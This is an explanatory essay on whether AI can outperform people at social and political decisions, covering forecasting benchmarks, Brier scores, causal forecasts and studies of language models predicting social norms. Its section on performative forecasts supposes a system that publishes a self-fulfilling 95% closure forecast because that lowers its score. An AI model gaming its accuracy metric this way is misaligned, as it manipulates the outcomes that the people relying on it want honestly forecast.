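# Could AI outperform humans at social and political decisions, and where is the limit?

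## What a social or political decision consists of, and what outperforming humans would mean

Social and political decisions settle how people who share a town, a country or an institution will treat one another, including which services to pay for, who qualifies for help, and whose claim takes priority when two conflict. These decisions require *value-laden judgements*, which depend both on facts and on what matters and how much. Examples include sentencing an offender, routing a new road and ending a strike.

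Whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make such decisions better than people do is partly a question of skill and partly one of legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that bind others. Someone can have one without the other. For example, an adviser may understand an issue better than the minister and still have no right to sign the order.

### Deciding and choosing

The traditional answer is that machines gather and analyse information and people judge. Its best-known defender was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot, in the 1960s. ELIZA scanned each typed sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn it into a reply, usually a question such as a psychotherapist might ask. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that Weizenbaum was startled at how quickly people became emotionally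 involved with such a simple program. The experience influenced his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

*Computer Power and Human Reason*, as summarized by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that a person can ultimately program. Choosing comes from judgement, which takes in emotions and other non-numerical factors and can compare unlike goods without first converting them into a common unit.

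That last claim is important, and Angus (1979) explains why in *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of the book. Anyone can add apples and oranges after relabelling them "pieces of fruit", but no rule of arithmetic determines whether the relabelling is sensible. Before any calculation can start, somebody has to see that the difference between an apple and an orange does not matter for the purpose at hand.

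The philosopher James Moor was not convinced that machines are incapable of making decisions. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguishes a narrow sense of deciding, in which tossing a coin is enough, from a broad sense that includes finding the options and evaluating them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already decided in the broad sense. It looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position by a weighted sum of features of the board, and adjusted the weights over many games until it beat a champion. Every game of checkers ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which gave the program a signal for which weights to change, but a town council has no comparable signal for its decisions.

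### The parts of a decision

Suppose a town runs two clinics and must save a fixed sum. It can close the north clinic, which has 9,000 mostly young users. It can close the south clinic, which has 4,000 mostly elderly users. Or it can shorten the hours at both.

Suppose for a moment that only the total harm counts. Write *h*(N) for the average harm to a north user if the north clinic closes, and *h*(S) for the average harm to a south user if the south clinic closes. Closing the north clinic is then the lesser evil when

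9,000 × *h*(N) < 4,000 × *h*(S),

that is, when a south user would lose more than 2.25 times as much as a north user. Research can supply a good deal of what goes into the two averages: how much farther people would travel, how many appointments they would miss, how many would end up in hospital. But no survey can show how many missed contraception appointments weigh as much as one untreated heart condition. That is the problem of the apples and oranges again. Nor is it a fact that only the total counts. Shorter hours would cost 13,000 people something, and a resident might still think this fairer than costing 4,000 people a great deal, even if the total came out higher.

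The choice breaks down into parts, and they call for different kinds of work.

| Part of the decision | In the clinic case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting consequences | How many south users would go without treatment if they had to travel north? | Facts, though some arrive only after the closure |
| Knowing what people accept | Would residents see closing the south clinic as abandoning the old? | Facts about people's attitudes |
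| Weighing values | How much inconvenience to the young outweighs a danger to the old? | No fact alone |
| Applying rules to persons | The town offers taxis to anyone who "cannot reasonably travel". Does that cover a man of 70 who drives only by day? | The facts and the wording in part, judgement for the rest |
| Combining conflicting interests | North users, south users and taxpayers rank the three options differently. Which option should the town take? | A method of combining, itself open to dispute |
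| Bargaining | Staff offer to forgo a pay rise if both clinics stay open. Should the town accept, or hold out for more? | Forecasts of what others will do, and a view of what is worth giving up |
| Holding authority | Who may close a clinic? | Law and consent, whatever anyone's skill |

Knowing what people accept is different from weighing values, though the two are easy to confuse. A system could predict attitudes perfectly without weighing any values. For example, a pollster or a machine could correctly find that seven in ten residents would tolerate closing the north clinic, but that fact doesn't settle whether the town should close it.

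The factual parts of a decision can also easily hide the value judgments in it. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only picked out the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Similarly, software that "recommends" closing the south clinic may only have counted users. The count gives every user equal weight, which is a value judgment that people either made deliberately or didn't notice.

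Moor does set one limit, which is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. He thinks this restriction is small because people rarely change their basic values, but the clinic case suggests that it is much larger. Everyone in the town may agree that health, fairness and care for the old matter, and the choice will still depend on how those values rank in this case. Moor could answer that his ban covers only the general ranking, not how it is applied, but few people hold a general ranking precise enough to say whether the threshold of 2.25 has been passed.

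### Three yardsticks

To claim that a machine outperforms people, we need a standard for judging one decider better than another. Moor distinguishes decisions with clear standards from those with fuzzy ones. In horse betting the standard is clear, so a bettor who keeps picking winners need not explain how. Grading is fuzzier. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so anyone assessing the professor looks at the justifications for them.

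Moor's example of a machine working under fuzzy standards is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and could explain its advice by citing them. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapies acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure measures agreement with experts, not how the patients fared or how good the explanations were. Expert agreement is therefore a third standard for judging decisions, besides results and the quality of reasons and procedure.

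All of them have defects when the decision is political. Results take years to come in, people dispute which ones to count, and the town sees only the results of the option it took. Agreement with the expert panel can't show that a machine is better than the panel, because the machine would lose marks wherever it was right and the panel was wrong. The choice of whose agreement to measure also matters, since health planners and residents may want different things. Judging by reasons favours whoever argues well, and the reasons a decision-maker gives may not be the ones that produced the decision.

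Besides argument, procedure includes hearing the people a decision affects and leaving them a way to contest it. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, there is "no basis on which one can challenge" it.

Suppose the town's software recommends closing the north clinic and the town complies. Two years later, hospital admissions have risen by less than independent analysts think they would have under either alternative, so the software did well on results. But it did badly on agreement, because most residents had wanted shorter hours at both clinics, and badly on reasons and procedure, because it issued only a score that nobody could question. A council that held hearings, explained its decision carefully and shortened the hours could have done well on agreement, reasons and procedure but ended up with more people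 in hospital. Which of them decided better depends on how much each criterion should count, which is itself a value judgement.

### Better than whom

Comparing AI with humans also requires specifying which humans. *Hardwiring Hercules* (Cox, 2026) describes how the dispute over automated decisions tends to go. Critics object that machines are opaque, biased and careless of human dignity. Defenders answer that people have the same faults, so the objections show only a need for better decisions, whoever makes them. This reply is fair in that it holds machines to the standard of actual people instead of ideal ones, but its strength depends on which people they are compared with.

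An AI system that outperforms one person or group at decisions about the clinics does not necessarily outperform another. It could be compared with a resident picked at random, a health planner with twenty years' experience, the elected council, or the planner working with an AI system. Forecasting clinic use better than a random resident is a low bar, and it is little evidence that the system would outperform the planner. The council is harder to compare with because its decisions come from debate, votes and pressure rather than from a single judge. Those decisions may be worse than what its wisest member would have done alone, but residents still have a reason to accept them that they don't have for that member's private opinion. Comparing the system with a planner who already uses AI tests whether the planner still adds anything.

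### Three senses of "cannot"

People who say that a machine cannot make social and political decisions may mean that it cannot yet, that it never could in principle, or that it would be wrong to let it. A good enough test result would refute the first claim. The second needs an argument about what any machine must lack, and that lack matters here only if people do not share it. Moor gives the example of the halting problem: no computer can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. This limit seems to apply to people as well. Test results alone cannot refute the third claim, because it concerns which decisions people ought to hand over to machines.

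Weizenbaum's writings contain all three. In the passage of his book that Angus reprints, he says that the limits of computers are a matter of "oughts", and that because we have no way to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes the ban provisional, so it would lapse if somebody built a wise computer. But on the same page, which Berry (2024) quotes at greater length in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum also objects unconditionally, granting that a computer may reach "correct" judicial decisions, but "always and necessarily" on bases that no human being should accept.

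The computer scientist John McCarthy read Weizenbaum's book as denying that computers could reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum rejected that reading in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), where he repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence and that present ignorance is no ground for calling something impossible. He did hold that a computer learns about the world by a different route from a human being, so its intelligence must stay alien to some human affairs. He also opposed machine psychotherapy, even if it "cured" people, because he feared it would teach patients to regard themselves as objects. By 1985 he was making a claim of principle, telling an interviewer that computers "cannot, in principle, ask value laden questions" (quoted in Today in Science History).

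Moor has a good answer to the argument from alienness. An outsider may lack information, but an informed outsider can be competent, as a foreign doctor can be when treating people whose customs the doctor doesn't share. Moor also points out that Weizenbaum never says what he means by the "bases" of a decision. If he means the machine's inner workings, it is unclear why they should matter when the decisions are good. If he means the justifications the machine could give, these might be excellent.

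None of this answers the worry about psychotherapy, which is about how people are affected when a machine does the job, even if it does it well. Moor can only offer a competing reason: if computers made some medical decisions far better than people, the lives saved would be a powerful moral reason to let them, even where people would prefer to decide for themselves. Anyone who says "not rightly" has to name what outweighs that reason.

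### What a language model is

Most of the systems that researchers now compare with people on such questions are *language models*, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to continue it, then trained further to answer and act usefully. The developer splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to assign a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts those numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. Reducing this penalty over trillions of tokens makes the model learn grammar and facts, and also how people argue about fairness,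 duty and blame.

That alone produces a system that continues text, which differs from answering a question. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reward, a score that training pushes the system to increase. To reply, the model produces one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. Many models write out intermediate steps before the answer.

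Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules himself, and MYCIN's developers wrote its rules. Angus explains that instructions for the computers of that time had to contain all the information needed, because the machines lacked the shared background that people take for granted. A language model absorbs much of that background from text, without anyone writing it a rule about clinics. Given a description of the town's choice, a current model will generate questions about whether the elderly users can travel, whether the young have other places to go, and what the town owes to each group. The 1985 claim has failed if asking value-laden questions just means producing them, but it still stands if the answer must matter to the one who asks, in which case the claim is more about caring than about computing.

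But a language model's justification, even a persuasive one, is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer than MYCIN's explanations were. MYCIN's explanations cited rules it had applied, while a language model produces its justification in the same way as any other text.

In *Judging Computation*, Berry maintains that such a system still produces a computed decision, not an exercise of judgement as people understand it. That describes the mechanism correctly, but it would rule out judgement only if judgement were defined by its mechanism. People normally assess a judge or a planner by their decisions and the reasons for them. Some developers now explicitly train for judgement. In its constitution for its model Claude, quoted by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, Anthropic says that it generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures".

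## Predicting what a policy will do

Machines have a longer record of matching or beating people at predicting consequences than at any other part of a decision. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting such things as whether a student would pass or a parolee would reoffend. In clinical prediction a trained professional judges the case, while in statistical prediction a clerk enters a few facts about it into a formula derived from earlier cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professional.

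Later reviews agreed. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals in 6% to 16%. The professionals did relatively worse when they had interview material. Sunstein (2025), in *Imperfect Oracle*, attributes human error to bias, which pushes judgements in the same wrong direction, and to noise, which makes the same person judge the same case differently from one day to the next. A fixed formula has no noise, but it can still carry a bias from the cases used to build it.

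Meehl also saw where formulas fail. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this would discard the forecast, but the formula doesn't account for broken legs. The answers to political questions often depend on facts like this, such as a resignation or a court ruling.

Language models can take such facts into account because they can read the news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model research a question separately, choosing each search based on what the last one found, and each produces a probability. A supervising copy then looks for where they disagree and runs more searches to settle those points. Finally, a statistical correction moves the combined probability away from 50%,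 because language models tend to hedge and may answer 60% where 85% would be right.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 80% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasters need a score that works with probabilities. The usual one is the *Brier score*,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if the event fails to happen the same forecast scores 0.64. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Researchers average the score over many questions.

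If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score works out as

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. The second term is due to chance, and skill cannot remove it. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, even a perfect forecaster will score 0.21 on average.

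### The dispute over parity

Superforecasters are the hardest people for AI to beat at prediction. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found that the experts barely beat chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people, the superforecasters, who were good at it. Matching them is therefore much harder than matching the officials who usually forecast a policy's effects.

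The main comparison is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. Every two weeks it gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from published statistics. An example is whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half are *market questions*, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. An example is whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

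When *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced its forecasting test, language models did significantly worse than the median superforecaster. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). They projected that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

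It happened sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the actual one if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for the leading system (from Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a difference real only if the value is below 0.05. High values don't prove equality, since a small real gap could also produce them. But on dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table.

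Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. The company points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which do better than individuals, and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The superforecasters and the current AI systems also answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores. The institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

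The other complaint is that ForecastBench shows many systems the market price for each question, which they can copy. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5 more or less did this, as its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. A system that only repeats the market price has shown no judgement of its own. Good Judgment adds that when the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, the system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers.

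In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the charge of copying market prices against the published forecasts. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some cited them in their reasoning. Copying alone would not have matched the scores of either the superforecasters or Cassi. On the benchmark's newer scale, where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, submitting the displayed prices unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

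That is a better answer to the charge against Cassi than to the charge against AI systems in general. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Alur and colleagues provide better evidence of independent skill. They tested their system on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. The system alone was slightly less accurate than the market, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the market alone, an improvement that copying the market could not have produced.

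A town deciding which clinic to close can't give an AI a market price, because nobody runs a betting market on the outcome. Without prices, the institute's own simple test models scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than giving the same guess every time. Those models also had no search tools, so the result is a lower bound on what AI can do without a market, but it shows how much of a good score can come from the market price.

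The obvious remedy is to have people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In October Harford reported that the institute was still gathering the human forecasts, and no results had appeared by early December.

The forecasting site Metaculus already runs such a contest. In its spring 2026 round, which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that AI systems also answered. The professionals could talk to one another, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the machines. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten AI systems that had done best on other questions. On a question that resolves "yes", the machines' score is

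100 × ln(machines' probability / professionals' probability),

so a negative number means that the professionals gave more weight to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, which is roughly the difference between forecasting 57% and forecasting 70% for something that occurs. In spring 2026 it was −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts it at −0.26 for the summer, or about 69.8% against 70%, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

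This contest addresses several of Good Judgment's objections, since the questions are shared, the human forecasts are fresh and the people can confer. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's contests as showing professionals ahead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in the 2026 rounds. The remaining human advantage may lie in resisting the crowd's view. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters beat a prediction market on 16 US Senate races. Their Brier score was 0.086 against the market's 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. But the sample is small, Good Judgment is an interested party, and the comparison included no AI system.

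In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains why he thinks AI caught up with human forecasters. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he doubted that language models could compete. He now thinks he had overrated intuition, which people often use in place of analysis they have no time to do. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and for one question the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

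### How much there is to predict

Whether AI will now pull ahead of people at forecasting depends partly on how much room is left for improvement. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that people are already near the limit and that most of the remaining error is chance, which is the *q*(1 − *q*) term in the Brier score. Nobody can check this directly, because *q* can't be observed. Their prediction will look right if AI scores level off at about the human level over the next year or two, and wrong if the scores keep improving.

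The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known evidence that some social outcomes are very hard to predict. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge. It used data from a study that had followed US families from a child's birth, covering 4,242 families and almost 13,000 variables. Participants used the data up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it was evicted, and whether the main carer lost a job or took job training. The organisers gave participants the outcomes for half of the families and held back others for the final test.

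The teams submitted 160 valid entries, many of them using advanced machine learning. The organisers measured them by the share of variance explained,

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average),

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a method no better than giving everyone the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that a researcher had picked.

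The Challenge is a strong warning about decisions on individuals, such as bail, but it is weaker evidence about policies that affect thousands of people. Suppose each of the 4,000 users of the south clinic has an independent 2% chance of a hospital stay after a closure. Nobody could predict which users would end up in hospital, but the total would probably fall between about 62 and 98, because individual luck mostly averages out. A shock that hits everyone together, such as a bad flu winter or a bus strike, doesn't average out.

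Sunstein argues that AI will never be able to predict some things accurately. One reason, given in his earlier article *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), is that some outcomes depend on how people influence one another, so a small accident early on can decide whether a song becomes a hit or a protest grows. Another is that people may hide what they want until they see others speak up, which makes revolutions hard to foresee. A planner could know every resident's age and address and still be unable to predict whether closing the south clinic would start a campaign that brings down the council.

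Most of these obstacles limit human forecasters as well as machines. Sunstein names one that can favour people, local knowledge. A receptionist at the south clinic may know that dozens of patients come mainly because one nurse speaks their language, and if nobody has written that down, no search will find it. But this advantage disappears once someone asks the receptionist and records the answer.

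### Forecasts that change what happens

A published forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can change what it predicts. Alur and colleagues use the technical term *performative* prediction for tasks in which predictions influence the outcomes. A forecast can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. If the town publishes a forecast that the south clinic will soon close, nurses may look for other jobs, making closure more likely. If it publishes a forecast that closure would put 60 more people in hospital, the council may provide a bus to the north clinic and prevent those admissions. The second forecast would then score badly for accuracy even though it helped the town.

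A forecast that influences its own outcome can also be accurate without being good advice. Suppose that publishing a 10% chance of closure would reassure the nurses, who would stay and make the true chance 10%, while publishing a 95% chance would drive them away and make the true chance 95%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected Brier score, *q*(1 − *q*), would be 0.09 for the first and 0.0475 for the second. A system trained only to lower its score on outcomes that it influences would therefore do better by publishing the 95% forecast, which helps to close the clinic.

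Today's benchmarks mostly avoid the problem, because one more entry in a forecasting contest has little effect on a war or an election. The problem would become serious if governments relied on a few systems. Harford raises this worry about forecasts that powerful companies control, and quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

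### What the closure would cause

In all the contests described so far, forecasters predict whether an event will happen. A council choosing between clinics needs different information because, as de Neufville says, people who make decisions have to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, separates three kinds of question, which look like this in the clinic case:

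- A plain forecast asks whether hospital admissions in the town will exceed 650 next year.
- A conditional forecast asks whether they will exceed 650 if the town closes the south clinic.
- A causal forecast asks how many more admissions there will be with the closure than there would have been without it.

Anyone can score the plain forecast at the end of the year by counting admissions. They can score the conditional forecast only if the closure goes ahead. The causal forecast is about how much the closure would change admissions that year, which nobody can observe directly because the town will have the year either with the closure or without it.

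Suppose two forecasters both predict 640 admissions if the south clinic closes. If it stays open, one expects 600 and the other 630, so the first thinks closing it would cause 40 extra admissions and the second thinks it would cause 10. The town closes the clinic and counts 640. Both forecasters get a perfect score, although the council wanted to know the effect of the closure and their estimates of it differed fourfold.

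Good conditional forecasts don't solve this, because the circumstances that lead a council to close a clinic may affect people's health as well. Say there is an even chance of a budget crisis, in which the county would also cut home nursing. Admissions would then be 660 with the clinic open, against 600 in a normal year, and closing it would add 20 in either case. The council closes the clinic with probability 0.8 in a crisis and 0.2 otherwise. Across the cases in which it closes, average admissions are

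0.8 × 680 + 0.2 × 620 = 668,

and across the cases in which it stays open they are

0.2 × 660 + 0.8 × 600 = 612.

Two perfectly accurate conditional forecasts therefore differ by 56, of which 20 is the closure's true effect and 36 comes from the crisis.

Comparing cases with the same background conditions solves this problem. The difference is 680 − 660 = 20 in a crisis and 620 − 600 = 20 in a normal year. Alexander suggests that AI systems could make such comparisons on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but only moderately expensive for a machine to work through. The method still fails if it leaves out a condition that matters, and no one can tell whether it has from a good record on plain forecasts.

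The evidence on AI is thinner and less favourable here. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on unconditional ones. In November 2026 the experts he spoke to still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess how they compared with a person of average intelligence. The institute is turning to Freeciv, a civilisation-building strategy game, for causal questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can measure its effect and score forecasts of it. The game is far simpler than a town, but researchers can at least use it to test whether a system confuses what accompanies a decision with what the decision causes.

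Governments could run a similar test on real policies when they act in many places. A health ministry that had to close forty clinics over two years could choose at random which twenty to close first. The difference in admissions between the two groups during the first year would give an estimate of the effect of closure, and the ministry could score planners and AI systems on how close their forecasts came to that estimate.

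## Knowing what people find acceptable

A council also has to anticipate what residents will accept, and elected politicians are bad at this. For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 488 representatives in Belgium, Canada and Germany what share of the public supported various policies, then compared the answers with surveys. The politicians were off by 17.6 percentage points on average, compared with 20.9 for ordinary citizens. In 29% of cases they were wrong about which side had the majority, and most of these errors were on policies where at least 60% of the public was on one side. They were no better at estimating the views of their own party's voters.

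Walgrave and colleagues did not test any AI systems. The most direct comparisons between AI and people concern *social norms*, the shared views of what behaviour is appropriate in a given situation. Norms are a hard test because they are mostly unwritten and depend on context. For example, singing is normal in church but odd in a lift.

### How researchers score knowledge of a norm

Researchers ask many people to rate how appropriate a behaviour is in a situation and treat the average rating as the norm. They then score each person or model by how far their ratings are from that average.

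In an invented example, five people rate talking on the phone on a bus from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Their ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, which average 4.4, so they are off from the average by 2.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 3.6. A model that predicts 3.9 is off by 0.5, closer than four of the five people. The person who answered 4 is closer than the model here, but would have to stay about this close to the average in many other scenarios to beat it overall. The overall score is the *mean absolute error*, the average of these distances across scenarios.

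In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as flirting and eating, with 15 situations, such as a job interview and a bus, to make 555 scenarios. They had ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had rated 50 scenarios, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating for each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three later models.

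| Model | Mean absolute error (0–9 scale) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with its estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the participants could give only whole numbers.

### Why the average favours a model

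Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, describes the game as rigged in favour of humans, since the right answers are whatever humans typically say. That is true of humans as a group, whose average has zero error by definition. The scoring is harder on individuals, because a person's rating mixes a sense of the norm with a personal view, and the personal view counts as error. For example, the passenger who gave phone calls an 8 may know that most people dislike them.

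The tasks also differed, because the model had to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared standard more than their own taste.

A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, tested this by asking 320 people to estimate the population average itself. The six models in the comparison still clearly beat the average person, so the difference in tasks doesn't fully explain their advantage. People often gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong.

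Averaging people's estimates made them much more accurate, because one person's overestimate tended to cancel out another's underestimate. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models made similar mistakes. Combinations of human and model estimates were substantially more accurate than either alone.

The arithmetic shows why. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size *s*, and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

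*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Averaging four estimates halves the error if their errors are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0). Among the four models that Strimling and colleagues tested, the correlations between errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. With that average correlation, combining four models reduces the error by only about a fifth, and adding more similar models could not reduce it by more than about 30% in total.

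Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Three of the four models rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because their ratings reflected reading a novel, while people thought of hymns and scripture. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more appropriate than people did, perhaps because fiction presents it more favorably than other cinemagoers see it.

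A council that gets the same answer from four AI systems with correlations of 0.49 has about as much information as 1.6 independent systems would give. *Wisdom from Diversity* reports that averaging several models' responses to headlines chosen to elicit bias can make the bias worse, because the models are too similar.

### Ninety societies

The American results don't generalize to the rest of the world. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

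The models' estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For each scenario, the researchers correlated the estimated and real ratings across societies. The average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within a single society, however, the models were quite good at identifying which behaviours people found more acceptable, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87.

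Both results are possible because societies agree about so much. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) describes the similarities as much greater than the differences. A system that used only the world average for each scenario could therefore do fairly well in most societies.

The models also outperformed a smaller share of individuals than in the American study. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than 82% of respondents, while the other three models beat between 46% and 58%. GPT-5.4 beat anywhere from 2% to 92% of respondents, depending on the society. When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth to its estimates for Australia.

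About 70% of the survey respondents were students, so the samples were not representative. That probably doesn't explain the poor results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students made little difference.

Newer models may be better at telling groups apart. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 group differences in European opinion surveys. The models got the direction right about 79% to 83% of the time, counting "no difference" as half right, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. The Claude models still missed some real variation, giving the national figure for 14% to 20% of the differences. The surveys also measured opinions, which may be better documented than manners.

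### Learning norms without living among people

Some theories hold that people can learn norms only by living with others, making mistakes and seeing the reactions. The American results are strong evidence that predicting norms doesn't require this experience. A language model has never been to a job interview, yet it predicts what Americans think about job interviews better than almost any American. Whether judging well requires a shared human life is a separate question.

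But the models learned from text by people who had lived with these norms, so the experience was still necessary, even if it wasn't the model's own. This suggests that models will be weakest on norms that people rarely write about, and the 90-society results fit this. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences more explicitly when the behaviour is vulgar.

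Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. None of the four models reproduced the differences between people's answers in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the questionnaire was the same Arabic text. The researchers compared the models only with locals, so the results don't show that models know less about other cultures than most people do. An Algerian would presumably know more about Algeria than the models, but a Swede who had never been there might do as badly as they did.

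Strimling and colleagues suggest that the mistakes models share may mark a limit on what text can teach, but some of the evidence is against this. GPT-4.5's largest error was about waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.0 and people rated 7.7. The three later models also learned from text and were off by between 0.1 and 1.1 points, so text alone must be enough to get this rating roughly right. Mumbling at the cinema is a better candidate for a limit, since all four models rated it two to three points lower than people did.

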